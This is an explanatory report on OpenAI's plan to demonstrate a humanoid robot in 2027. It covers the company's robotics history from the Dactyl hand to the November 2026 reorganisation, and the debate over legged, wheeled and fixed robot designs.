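# OpenAI's plan to build a humanoid robot and show it in 2027

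## What Sam Altman said about a humanoid robot, and when

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, plans to build a humanoid robot and demonstrate one in 2027. A humanoid robot is roughly the size and shape of a person, with a torso, two arms with hands, and usually two legs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the plan public in three interviews published between 26 August and 12 September 2026.

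Altman's public statements about a humanoid robot amount to a few sentences in interviews that were mostly about other things. Much of the later coverage is based on earlier coverage, and the wording has gradually changed.

### Some vocabulary

A robot's form factor is its overall shape and layout, such as a humanoid, a wheeled base with two arms, or a single arm bolted to a factory floor. In all of these, actuators move the joints. An actuator is usually a motor with gearing, sensors and control electronics in one unit. A humanoid needs dozens of them, counting those in the hands.

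The software that drives the actuators is a policy, a learned program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. When the robot lifts a cup, for example, cameras and joint sensors register where the cup and the arm are, the policy computes a small movement from those readings, and the actuators carry it out. This cycle repeats many times a second until the cup is lifted. Engineers often train a policy on examples, and one way to get them is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. A person can also use teleoperation to do the job itself, and someone watching a video can't always tell that apart from a robot working on its own.

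A general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is a large model trained for language, code and images, not specially for robots. Such a model may work out from a photograph that a cup belongs in the dishwasher, but turning a robot's wrist to put it there is a different task. When Altman speaks of a robot's "brain", he means the AI software that both decides what to do and controls the movement. The humanoid maker Figure's Helix system, announced in February 2025, separates slower processing of vision and language from faster motor control, according to Jennifer Mossalgue in *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software*, an analysis for the newsletter The Rundown AI. Figure reported using about 500 hours of teleoperated behaviour as training material.

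### The statements of August and September

Before the interviews, Altman had advertised for robot builders in a hiring post. The post described a near-term goal of robots that help specialists build infrastructure and a long-term goal of "everyone having a personal robot doing anything they need", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*. eWeek's *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI's Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push* also quotes the post as seeking engineers to "program and manufacture robots that are useful for society". The phrase "personal robot" doesn't specify a shape, but Altman later committed to a humanoid.

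Altman first discussed a humanoid robot in Alex Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), a long article based on interviews with the company's leaders that TIME published on 26 August. According to Mossalgue, Heath reported that OpenAI would "definitely" make humanoid robots and that Altman believes everyone should eventually have a personal one.

Heath also hosts a podcast called Sources, and Altman was the guest on its launch episode on Tuesday 1 September. Sources' *Trailer* lists robots among the topics. When Heath asked whether OpenAI was working on humanoids or data-center machines, Altman replied, "Both." He also said, "We will definitely do a humanoid," according to humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*, which quotes both remarks. He added that OpenAI would do other form factors too. The full episode, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI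 backlash*, is available only to Sources subscribers, so these remarks are mostly quoted second-hand.

humanoid.guide reads Altman's answer of "both" as ruling out a plan in which OpenAI would write a general robot model and leave the bodies to other companies. In the same conversation, Altman called the brain harder than the body and gave the usual argument for a human shape, that homes, tools and workplaces suit human bodies. He put industrial infrastructure and manufacturing ahead of household use.

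Altman gave the 2027 date in an interview with Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, in San Francisco on Friday 11 September. Fortune released the video the next day with a short article, Shontell's *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026). Altman spoke of a "cool demo in 2027", and said that robots would not be walking the streets for a few years after that. Neither the TIME article nor the reported podcast remarks included a date.

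Altman mentioned the robot as an aside in an hour-long interview about a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, with a public warning that AI could destroy humanity. Shontell's article covers the risk to humanity, the speed of model development, whether people can control stronger AI, and the timing of OpenAI's stock market listing, but it doesn't mention robots. Neither does Shontell's account in Fortune's morning newsletter two days later, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's exclusive interview with Fortune's Alyson Shontell* (2026). The original remark is in the video and in the edited transcript that the magazine published on 15 September as *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

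Some outlets reported the aside at once. On 13 September the Russian newspaper Vedomosti ran *Глава OpenAI анонсировал презентацию человекоподобного робота в 2027 году* ("Head of OpenAI announced presentation of humanoid robot in 2027", 2026). The Russian technology site iXBT.com covered it the same day in *«Мы покажем что-то впечатляющее»* ("We will show something impressive", 2026), by a writer who signs as Dexter. The phrase in that headline appears to be a translation of "cool demo".

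The second half of Altman's remark, that robots would reach the streets a few years after the demonstration, got less attention than the first but is probably a better guide to what to expect. If the demonstration comes in 2027, that puts everyday humanoids at around 2030. Altman had already described a similar scene in May 2025, when he told Bloomberg, in remarks that Hola repeated, that the world had not yet had its "humanoid robots moment". He imagined going down a street while "like seven robots" walk past. "It's gonna feel very sci-fi," he said. The 2027 demonstration would be an early step towards that, and Altman has not presented it as anything more.

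### The second round of coverage, in October

Many readers probably first read about the plan later, in the second half of October, and may have taken it for news of that week. Fortune had rerun its interview on 5 October as a magazine feature, Shontell's *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (2026). On 17 October the technology site Engadget published Husain Parvez's *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (2026), which combined the podcast remarks about the brain and the body with the 2027 target from Fortune. Three days later, bdnews24.com in Bangladesh published *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* (2026), and ynet in Israel published Daniela Ginzburg's *ChatGPT מקבל גוף* (2026), or "ChatGPT gets a body".

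Only the coverage dates from October. The podcast came out on 1 September, almost seven weeks before the Engadget article, and the Fortune video came out on 12 September, five weeks before it.

Some reports also slightly overstated Altman's promise. He said "demo". Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Announces Humanoid Robot Debut For 2027* (2026) called it a debut, which a reader could easily take to mean a product launch. Ginzburg wrote of a first prototype, which implies that no prototype will exist before 2027, though a company that means to show a working robot that year will presumably have built several before showing one. The bdnews24.com headline kept "demo" and is closest to what Altman said.

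### What OpenAI has not disclosed

As of its September coverage, humanoid.guide could list a good deal that was missing. Citing Forbes, it noted that OpenAI had disclosed no prototype, delivery schedule, production target or manufacturing partner. It added that the company had not described the design, named a first application, or settled in public who would do the final assembly. A specification and a price belong on the same list. Set against what Altman has said, the gaps look like this:

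| Subject | What Altman has said | What OpenAI has not disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Body | A humanoid, and other form factors as well | Prototype, design, specification |
| Timing | A demo in 2027; no robots walking the streets for a few years after | Month of the demo, delivery schedule, release date |
| Use | Infrastructure and manufacturing first, homes later | First application |
| Scale | Everyone should eventually have a personal robot | Production target, price |
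| Maker | OpenAI will build a humanoid of its own | Manufacturing partner, place of final assembly |

A demonstration would need very little of what is in the right-hand column. One hand-built machine, whatever its cost, would keep the promise as Altman worded it. The aspiration in the fourth row would need everything in that column, and no public information yet connects the demonstration to that aspiration. Mossalgue called the August commitment "a statement of intent", which still fits because the Fortune interview named a year but changed nothing else.

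### Early reactions

Commentators mostly read the announcement as a move to own the hardware and, through it, the data. John Koetsier, who covered the plan for Forbes and summarised the article on a personal site as *OpenAI Is Making A Humanoid Robot*, called it a "massive strategic shift" towards vertical integration, in which one company makes both the intelligence and the body. Koetsier wrote that OpenAI had learned the hard way that physical AI needs large amounts of data from real interaction, and that it must build robots to get it. According to humanoid.guide, such data would record what a robot attempted, how hard it gripped and what moved as a result.

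Mossalgue made the same argument more cautiously. Owning the robot would let OpenAI choose which examples to gather, revise a model and test it again on the same machine, but Mossalgue wrote that whether this would lead to better robots "remains uncertain". Mossalgue's evidence was an OpenAI job posting, visible on 6 September, for someone to run robotics operations, covering data-collection facilities, operators, rigs, downtime and data quality. The posting is good evidence that OpenAI was working on the problem, but it does not show how large the programme was or establish that OpenAI had a fleet of robots collecting data.

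The job listings are also the best evidence that Altman meant what he said about OpenAI building the robot's body. According to humanoid.guide, Forbes counted 19 open robotics positions in San Francisco, including four focused on actuators. One of those four covered motors, transmissions, sensing and heat, and involved working with manufacturing partners on production-ready designs. OpenAI would have little use for such an engineer if it planned to put its model on another company's robot.

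The next most common reading was that OpenAI was challenging the companies already building humanoids. Dexter's headline in September called the robot a competitor to Optimus, the humanoid that Tesla is developing. Parvez grouped OpenAI with Tesla and the Chinese carmaker XPENG. Mossalgue named Figure and Tesla as the more direct rivals, but cautioned that overlapping ambitions do not establish "comparable readiness". OpenAI took part in Figure's $675 million funding round in 2024, according to humanoid.guide, and Figure ended the collaboration in February 2025 to develop its robot intelligence in-house. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, argued at the time that hardware and AI have to be integrated. OpenAI, an AI developer now planning its own hardware, has since reached much the same position. Koetsier expected the pressure to extend to robot companies that license their AI from the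 large laboratories, and noted that global humanoid shipments had risen 272% in the first half of 2026.

The doubts were about manufacturing and came mainly from Forbes. According to humanoid.guide, citing the Forbes article, Tesla began producing Optimus units roughly five years after announcing the programme, but had not shipped any to customers and had missed a target of about 10,000 units in 2025. Koetsier quoted Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, describing the humanoid as "the hardest product to scale manufacturing", but was still enthusiastic about OpenAI's entry. Because humanoid.guide took most of this from Forbes, the two are roughly one source. Their doubts concern selling robots in quantity and have little bearing on whether OpenAI can show one in 2027.

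Commentators mostly don't raise privacy, although one would expect them to. A personal robot of the kind Altman describes would carry cameras around people's homes, and these same commentators say the product line appeals to OpenAI partly because of the data. Neither Koetsier's summary nor humanoid.guide mentions privacy. Mossalgue's list of what Altman's hopes for the home leave unresolved includes capabilities, safety validation, manufacturing and timing, but not privacy.

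## OpenAI's robotics teams from 2016 to the reorganisation of November 2026

OpenAI has twice dissolved a separate robotics team, in 2020 and in November 2026. In between, it invested in other companies' robots and then went back to hiring its own engineers. It made most of these changes because its view of how a robot would get its intelligence had changed, but the humanoid maker Figure forced one of them by ending its partnership with OpenAI.

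### The household robot and the Dactyl hand

In June 2016, about six months after its founding, OpenAI (2016) published a list of technical goals signed by Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. One goal was a robot that could do basic housework. OpenAI planned to write only the software and run it on a robot that was "off-the-shelf; not manufactured by OpenAI". The founders noted that techniques already existed for specific chores, and they believed learning algorithms could become reliable enough for a general-purpose robot. They also called robotics "a good testbed" for AI. That helps explain why OpenAI later dropped robotics, because a company that wants robots mainly as a testbed can give them up when it finds a better one.

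The team's best-known work, Dactyl, used only a robot hand. OpenAI bought a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered model on sale since 2005, with 24 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) placed a block on the hand's palm and set a target orientation for the hand to turn it to. Each time the hand succeeded, they set a new target, until it dropped the block or got stuck.

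They trained the policy by reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations. In this method, software tries actions and gets a numerical reward for the good ones. At each step, the reward was the reduction in the angle between the block's actual and desired orientations. Reaching the goal added 5 points, and dropping the block subtracted 20.

Learning this way takes millions of attempts, far too many for a physical hand, so all the training took place in a simulator. But a simulator only roughly copies the real machine. OpenAI's applied force directly to the joints, for example, while the real hand pulls on tendons. A policy trained in only one simulation learns to rely on that simulation's errors and then fails on the real machine.

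The researchers' remedy was domain randomization, which means practising in a great many simulations that all differ slightly. For each new attempt the program drew fresh values for the physics:

- the masses of the block and the hand's parts, from half to one and a half times the normal value
- friction, from 0.7 to 1.3 times normal
- the size of the block, within 5% either way
- the strength and direction of gravity, by a small amount

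It also added sensor noise, delays and small random pushes. A separate vision system learned from rendered images with varied lighting, textures and camera positions. The policy had a memory, so it could infer the properties of the block and hand during an attempt. After the policy had handled a block for five seconds, the researchers could tell from the memory, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. A policy that can adjust like this has a fair chance of adjusting to the real hand too.

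Learning to turn the block took about 3 years of simulated experience without the variations and about 100 years with them. OpenAI's computers simulated the 100 years in roughly 50 hours. Over ten trials on the real hand, the policy trained with every variation achieved a median of 13 rotations in a row, compared with 0 for a policy trained without any. In simulation, the first policy achieved a median of 50, the most the test allowed.

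The ten real trials ranged from 1 rotation to 50. The video that Andrychowicz and colleagues linked to shows 50 in a row, matching the best trial. They also reported that the hand kept breaking and that this was one of the project's main difficulties.

### What the Rubik's Cube test measured

A year later, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) moved from the block to a Rubik's Cube, which is much harder to manipulate. The team also changed how it chose the variations. In 2018 people had set the ranges by hand, and the resulting block policy was fragile. When the team ran it again on the updated equipment, the median fell from 13 rotations to 2.

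The new method, automatic domain randomization, begins with a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real hand. Each physical quantity, such as friction, has a lower and an upper limit, which start equal. The program repeatedly fixes one quantity at one of its limits and tests the policy there. If average performance is above a set threshold, the program moves that limit outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, the program moves the limit back. Training therefore gets harder only as the policy improves. Over several months, the cube policy accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

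A standard solving program worked out how to solve the cube, and the test measured whether the hand could carry out the moves. For convenience, the researchers ran the test backwards, starting with a solved cube and having the hand scramble it, which is equally difficult. They used the same randomly chosen scramble for every trial. It took 26 quarter-turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube, 43 steps in total. A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one step. Completing 22 steps counted as half the scramble.

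| Practice in simulation | How the policy knew the angle of each face | Half scramble | Full scramble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-set variations, about two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic variations, about two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic variations, months (second-best policy) | Sensors inside the cube | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic variations, months (best policy) | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
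| Automatic variations, months (best policy) | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

Each row covers ten trials, so 20% means two successes. The full scramble is close to the hardest case, since only about three arrangements of a Rubik's Cube need 26 quarter-turns. On an ordinary scramble, the best policy would probably have scored between 20% and 60%. The bottom row is the most relevant to a household robot, because household objects don't contain sensors that report their own state. With cameras alone, the hand never finished, even though the researchers had cut a corner off each centre sticker to make the cube easier to read.

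The researchers also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand could still make several turns and flips in each case, but the researchers did not score those runs.

### The closure in 2020 and the shortage of data

OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020, a year after the cube result. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, first mentioned this publicly in 2021, in the Gradient Dissent podcast episode *What could make AI conscious?* OpenAI then confirmed it to VentureBeat. A spokesperson said the company was getting quicker results from other methods, including training models on people's judgements of their output.

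Zaremba attributed the decision to stop to a lack of data. A language model such as GPT-3 first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of existing text. After this stage, called pre-training, it can already do many tasks. Nobody had a comparable amount of robot data. The robotics team had hoped to make a lot of progress with reinforcement learning and data it generated itself, as in the Dactyl project. By 2021 Zaremba thought that pre-training made a model's intelligence about 100 times cheaper. He said the decision had been hard, that he still believed in the team's approach, and that a robotics company would probably have carried on. But OpenAI's aim was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn any task a person can, and work on language seemed likely to achieve it sooner.

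He also described two developments that might restart progress in robotics, and OpenAI later pursued both. Someone might find a natural way to collect a lot of robot data, or researchers might build very powerful video models, which would be easier to train to handle objects because they would already have learned how things move. He warned that such models would probably be huge and hard to run in real time.

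VentureBeat suspected that money was also a factor. Robotics is expensive, and the article listed efforts that had ended, including the company Rethink Robotics and the robot Asimo, which Honda had retired after more than a decade of work.

### Investing in 1X and Figure

After ChatGPT's success, OpenAI returned to robots as an investor. Its Startup Fund led a $23.5 million round in the humanoid maker 1X in March 2023 and joined a $100 million round in January 2024, according to Sacra's company profile *1X Technologies*. At the time, 1X was based in Norway, and its first humanoid, EVE, moved on wheels.

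OpenAI went further with Figure. It took part in the company's February 2024 funding round and also agreed to build specialised AI models for its humanoids, as Fortune (2024) reported. Peter Welinder, the OpenAI executive quoted on the deal, had been one of the researchers on both Dactyl papers. Much as in 2016, OpenAI supplied the software and another company supplied the machine. In March 2024 Figure showed its robot answering questions, identifying objects on a table, handing over an apple and tidying dishes. Song Sihang's (2026) history for the Chinese business site Huxiu, *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* ("OpenAI disbands its robotics team"), describes that demonstration as the model of how the partnership was meant to work.

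Figure ended the partnership on 4 February 2025. "We can't outsource AI for the same reason we can't outsource our hardware," said Brett Adcock, its chief executive, as reported in The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI partnership* (2025). Song explains that such partnerships are difficult in practice because the robot's maker sees how it moves and where it fails, while the AI company trains the model, so the two must agree on who collects the data and how it gets back into training. A company that does both can correct a failure faster. The Decoder added in a later headline that language models were becoming "smarter yet more commoditized", which would have made any one supplier easier to replace.

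By December 2024, OpenAI was a possible competitor to Figure as well as its partner. That month SiliconANGLE (2024) relayed a report that OpenAI, which still had stakes in both Figure and 1X, had considered developing its own humanoid. SiliconANGLE added that OpenAI could move faster by working with one of the two companies, or could spend part of its recent $6.6 billion funding round on buying an existing robot maker. This is the closest support for the story that OpenAI considered buying 1X, but it is weak, because a description of what OpenAI could do is not evidence of an offer or talks.

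### Building a second team

OpenAI began rebuilding a robotics team in 2024. That November it hired Caitlin Kalinowski, a hardware engineer who had worked at Apple and on Meta's Orion glasses, to lead robotics and consumer hardware. By early 2025, according to Song, the company was advertising jobs working on sensors and mechanical structures, so its plans already included a robot body. Kalinowski resigned in March 2026 in a dispute over OpenAI's work with the Pentagon. The dispute was not about robotics itself, but it left the programme without its most prominent hardware leader five months before Altman first promised a humanoid.

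A Business Insider investigation of January 2026 gives the best account of the new team's daily work. *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), summarises it. OpenAI started building a data-collection laboratory in San Francisco in February 2025, the month Figure left, and had since more than quadrupled its size. About 100 people worked there in three shifts. They teleoperated Franka robot arms with 3D-printed controllers called GELLO while cameras recorded the scene. Early tasks were as simple as putting a rubber duck in a cup, and later ones included folding laundry and putting bread in a toaster.

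The laboratory had one machine that resembled a humanoid, but most of the data came from the robotic arms. OpenAI also planned a second site in Richmond, California. The operation was an attempt to fix the data shortage that Zaremba had blamed in 2021, though 100 people moving robotic arms by hand produce data far more slowly than a simulator.

OpenAI also had a team working on Zaremba's other suggestion, powerful video models. Aditya Ramesh led a research group on world simulation, which builds models that predict how a scene will develop. OpenAI's video generator Sora belongs to the same line of work. Song writes that the robotics roadmap at the start of 2026 assumed that Sora-style models would first learn an intuition for physics from video, and that researchers would then distil it into policies for robots by training those policies to reproduce what the larger model had learned.

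Altman made the team public in a hiring post on 31 May 2026, writing that Ramesh's world-simulation research had evolved into OpenAI Robotics over the past year. Song calculates that the team lasted 166 days, from that post to 13 November. The figure is misleading, since OpenAI had been hiring for robotics since 2024 and running the laboratory for over a year.

Also in May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had considered turning robotics and consumer hardware into separate businesses that could raise money from outside investors. OpenAI shelved the idea. One reason, according to 凤凰网, was that OpenAI might still have had to include the new companies' assets and losses in its own accounts. In that case, a spin-out would have raised outside money without improving OpenAI's reported results. Robotics stayed inside the company and had to compete with its other projects for funds.

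Job adverts suggest that the team grew through the summer. Business Insider counted 11 robotics openings in May and 27 in September, with base salaries of up to $500,000. Altman's post of 31 May came with 19 openings. The adverts covered machine learning, control, electronics, actuators, firmware and data collection. These counts measure how many people OpenAI wanted to hire, and the number it hired may be quite different.

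### The reorganisation of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team, and OpenAI confirmed this to the magazine. According to Shao (2026), *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, the robotics researchers joined OpenAI's main research team under chief research officer Mark Chen, while the applied robotics and hardware teams joined the larger Applied organisation under Greg Brockman. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, was one of the four people who signed the household-robot goal in 2016.

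The change seems to have come quickly. OpenAI had registered for a booth at CoRL, a leading academic conference on robot learning held that week in Austin, Texas. The conference app and floor plan both showed it at booth 208, but Fortune found the booth empty, with no OpenAI logo.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that robotics remained a core part of the company's long-term vision and that it had reorganised to speed up the work. According to the spokesperson, researchers had expected at the start of the year to make progress by building on models like Sora. Since then, OpenAI's general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, had proved directly applicable to robots, so the company moved its roboticists in with the people who build those models. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had already heard about the change, took it to mean that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer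 a special problem". On this view, a robot is one more application of a general model, like a coding tool or a legal assistant.

Shao also describes OpenAI as needing to save money. The company reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter, was trying to close a new funding round and was preparing for a possible stock market listing in early 2027. Altman had told staff in 2025 to give up "side quests", and OpenAI had since dropped some projects, including Sora, to free computing power for its main products.

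Shao reports that OpenAI is still developing a humanoid and that Altman's target for a first public demonstration is still 2027. The spokesperson reportedly gave a broader assurance that OpenAI remains committed to bringing general-purpose robots into the world, which it could do without building a humanoid or meeting any particular date.

David Schnurr, an OpenAI engineer, responded on X that robotics research was continuing and that 15 robotics jobs were open. Zhong Chen (2026), in *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* ("OpenAI reorganises and disbands its robotics team"), pointed out that OpenAI had more than 800 openings in total, so robotics made up less than 2% of them. There had been 27 robotics openings in September, but the drop could reflect filled positions as well as cuts.

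### Faster progress or retreat?

Some evidence supports OpenAI's explanation. A month before the news, Nvidia researchers had published a simulated test in which GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of tasks, against 51.0% for the best specialised robot model. If general models keep improving at that rate, a separate group training its own robot models from video would soon be working on the slower method. Song also points out that OpenAI stopped its robotics research in 2020, whereas this time the work continues in other departments. On 14 November 凤凰网 still found adverts on OpenAI's website for engineers in motors and actuators, control software and on-board computing.

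But OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2021, when its spokesperson justified closing a robotics team by faster progress elsewhere, and robotics then disappeared from the company for several years. A separate team has its own leader to argue for people and computing power, whereas roboticists inside the main research group compete directly with work that earns money now, at a company trying to reduce its losses before a listing. The empty booth is weaker evidence of a loss of interest because a hurried merger would explain it equally well, though a company short of roboticists would normally want to be at CoRL.

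People in the robotics industry told Song that models like GPT-6 are helpful but still far from replacing models built for robots. In *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, a short commentary on the Fortune story, O'Shei (2026) cites Russ Tedrake of MIT, who has noted that companies with robots on factory floors collect data specific to each site, which general datasets cannot reproduce. The commentary also mentions the wish to cut costs before a listing. O'Shei accepts that a large remote model may plan a robot's tasks but expects the hard problems to remain on the machine itself.

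On balance, the explanation is convincing for the researchers but much less so for the hardware engineers. Better general models are a good reason to move people who train robot policies closer to people who train GPT-6, but not to move people who design motors. Brockman's organisation might bring those engineers closer to making a product, or it might only put their spending under tighter control, and outsiders would be unable to tell which for some months. The new structure also puts the robot's AI models and its hardware under different executives. That is a smaller separation than the one between OpenAI and Figure, but it goes against Adcock's argument for developing the two together.

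The data laboratories would be a better indicator of OpenAI's plans than any statement. If OpenAI believes that general models will control its robots, it may need fewer people teleoperating arms, or it may want the same people to test those models on real machines, as 凤凰网 suggests. When that article appeared, the day after Fortune's, OpenAI had not said what would happen to the laboratories or to any prototype, or how much money, staff and computing power robotics would get.

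## Choosing the shape: the case for and against a human form

Altman argues for a human shape, according to humanoid.guide, because people built their surroundings and tools to suit human reach, movement and grip. A robot with the same reach and hands could therefore use them unchanged, and one design could do many jobs. Instead of millions of specialised robots, Brett Adcock of Figure wants "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks". The roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes that line to attack it in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025).

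A human form saves the work of refitting the workplace. One humanoid maker told Sacra that conventional industrial robots need retrofits lasting 12 to 18 months, whereas a robot with two arms and two legs can quickly start working alongside people. The first jobs would be dangerous ones that nearly all workers leave within a year or two.

Most of this argument is about arms and hands. Using door handles, drawers, shelves and screwdrivers requires a hand at roughly human height, which a robot on wheels can have. Legs matter for stairs, ladders, raised thresholds and gaps too narrow for a wheeled base. Altman doesn't seem to think one shape suits everything, since he promised "other form factors as well".

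Whether a humanoid can do many jobs also depends at least as much on its control software as on its body. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robot AI company Physical Intelligence, says in Peterman's interview *Sergey Levine* that the hard part of robotics has always been generalisation, the ability to do a task with unfamiliar objects and in unfamiliar places. A robot whose body could in principle do a million jobs will do only those its software can handle. Physical Intelligence has worked on generalisation using robots without legs. Levine recalls a test in which a robot washing plates dropped one, drove over it and recorded it as clean.

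### Learning from recordings of people

Humanoid makers also argue that a human shape makes it easier to train robots on recordings of people. Figure says of humanoid robots that "their perspectives and kinematics mirror our own", in an announcement that Brooks also quotes. Kinematics here means the arrangement of the joints and how far each can move. Suppose a person wearing a head camera opens a drawer. If a robot has a camera at the same height and arms of similar proportions, engineers can use the recorded path of the person's hand for the robot's hand, with small corrections. If the robot has a single long arm ending in a suction cup, they must first work out which movement would have the same result, and sometimes there isn't one.

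People can make such recordings without a robot, which should make them cheaper than teleoperation. Tesla also uses this method for Optimus. Its workers wear helmets and backpacks carrying five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up.

Brooks doesn't believe robots will become dexterous this way. Video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses or what the fingers feel. People routinely find the right object among several in a bag by touch alone. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, guesses from published videos that robots trained on demonstrations are precise to about 1 to 3 cm, which is enough for folding towels. A reader of the essay objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that humanoid makers are promising to match all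 of human dexterity.

Makers of wheeled robots also train them on human examples, which suggests that learning from people does not require a full human form. Genesis AI, a French-American start-up, trains its wheeled robot Eno with $300 sensor gloves, reportedly at a fraction of the cost of teleoperation, according to *Genesis AI bets wheels beat legs in the robot race* (Popa, 2026). Sunday also uses a glove to collect examples for its wheeled household robot, Memo, as its founder Tony Zhao discusses in Heath's episode *Home robots are coming faster than you think*. Genesis AI's *Meet Eno* describes the robot's hands as an exact match for human hands in form and function, but Eno has no legs or head.

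So the training argument is a good reason to copy human hands and arms but a weak one to copy legs. Legs would still help a robot learn whole-body movements, such as kneeling to look under a sink or bracing to pull a heavy door. The argument also applies only to training on data from people. OpenAI's Dactyl hand learned entirely in simulation, where software can generate practice for a body of any shape.

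### Two legs, a wheeled base or a fixed arm

Makers have been moving towards wheels. In the first half of 2026, they launched more wheeled humanoids than two-legged ones for the first time, with 44 wheeled models, 41 two-legged ones and 6 of other kinds, according to industry figures in Li Yan (2026), *具身智能的“形态之争”* ("The battle over form in embodied AI"). The figures don't show which kind sold better.

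The term "humanoid" has broadened and can now include robots on wheels. China's new national standards count both wheeled and legged robots as humanoids, as an engineer at the carmaker SAIC-GM pointed out in Gasgoo's *SAIC-GM's Xu Xiaoshun* (2026). Altman's promise that OpenAI will "definitely do a humanoid" would arguably cover a wheeled robot.

**Stability.** A standing robot stays up while the combined centre of mass of the robot and its load is above the area between its wheels or feet. If a 100 kg wheeled robot has its front wheels 25 cm ahead of its centre of mass and holds a box 60 cm ahead of that centre, the box would have to weigh about 71 kg to tip it over. For a two-legged robot of the same weight with its toes 12 cm ahead, the limit is 25 kg unless it leans back. Walking robots have to keep calculating how far to lean, and Li notes that any error in gait or balance also makes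 the arms less precise. An arm bolted to the floor avoids the problem. Any wheeled robot will tip if it reaches out far enough with a heavy enough load, so Sacra's *Stable Wheeled Robots for Eldercare* overstates Memo's stability when it says the robot "cannot fall".

**Energy.** People store energy in their tendons at each step and reuse it at the next. Brooks points out that a purely mechanical walker can go down a gentle slope without a power supply. Current humanoids are stiffer, and their motors add a lot of energy whenever they start to lose balance. A wheeled base needs almost no energy to stand still, and a fixed arm can plug into the wall. Li also says wheeled robots run longer and need less upkeep, because legs add joints that use power and can break.

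**Stairs and clutter.** Legs should have a clear advantage in homes with stairs and clutter, but for now that advantage is mostly potential. The humanoid maker 1X built its two-legged NEO to handle stairs and move through a whole home, though this makes it slower at tasks, according to Sacra's *Wheeled Bases Trade Mobility for Reliability*. In the summer of 2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had yet demonstrated, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around just about any US home with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. Brooks, who founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes, described the homes in humanoid videos as "movie sets" with wide, clear walkways.

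**Payload.** Three wheeled robots launched in 2026 differ widely in how much they can lift with two arms. By Li's figures, Galbot's S1 can lift 50 kg, Fourier's GRW 16 kg and Pudu's D7 14 kg. Galbot designed the S1 for heavy industrial work and showed it lifting 30 kg crates at a trade show. Wheels make a large payload easier, but the arms still have to be strong enough to lift it.

**Cost.** NEO costs about $20,000, and Sunday is aiming for hardware under $10,000 by leaving out the legs, according to Sacra. Sunday's figure is a target for hardware, not a price, so the real gap may be smaller. A wheeled robot can also be expensive. Youibot, a Chinese maker of industrial robots, charges 299,000 yuan (a little over $40,000) for the basic version of its wheeled Xifeng and 499,000 yuan for a version with better sensors and a more flexible waist. It reports 4,000 preliminary orders.

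**Certification.** Factories have used fixed arms for about sixty years and know how to fence them off. Brooks writes that safety approval is hard to get even for wheeled robots, which won't fall on someone if the power fails. He doesn't expect full-size walking robots to be approved to share space with people until someone designs a much safer one.

Some makers are trying to combine legs and wheels. Deep Robotics' Lynx S10, a four-legged robot with wheels for feet, rolls on flat ground and can cross rough terrain. It weighs no more than 20 kg and runs for over three hours. In November 2026 Boston Dynamics put its humanoid Atlas on wheels, and the robot completed a 360-degree spinning jump on its first attempt, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026). The company calls the wheeled Atlas a research platform and does not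 plan to sell it.

### The critics and the humanoid makers' replies

Brooks began building humanoids at MIT in 1992, co-created the Roomba vacuum cleaner and founded Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of legless humanoids in two models. He also has a commercial interest, because his current company, Robust AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors. His essay caused a furor among roboticists, according to a newspaper profile that Robust AI reposted.

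Brooks objects more to the promise of a machine that can do any manual job than to legs. Such a machine would need human dexterity, which he thinks current methods won't produce, and it would have to be safe next to people. If it has to work behind a barrier, he suggests building a special-purpose machine for the job instead. He expects "humanoid" robots of the next fifteen years to have wheels for feet, one to three arms, and often simple grippers or suction cups in place of fingers.

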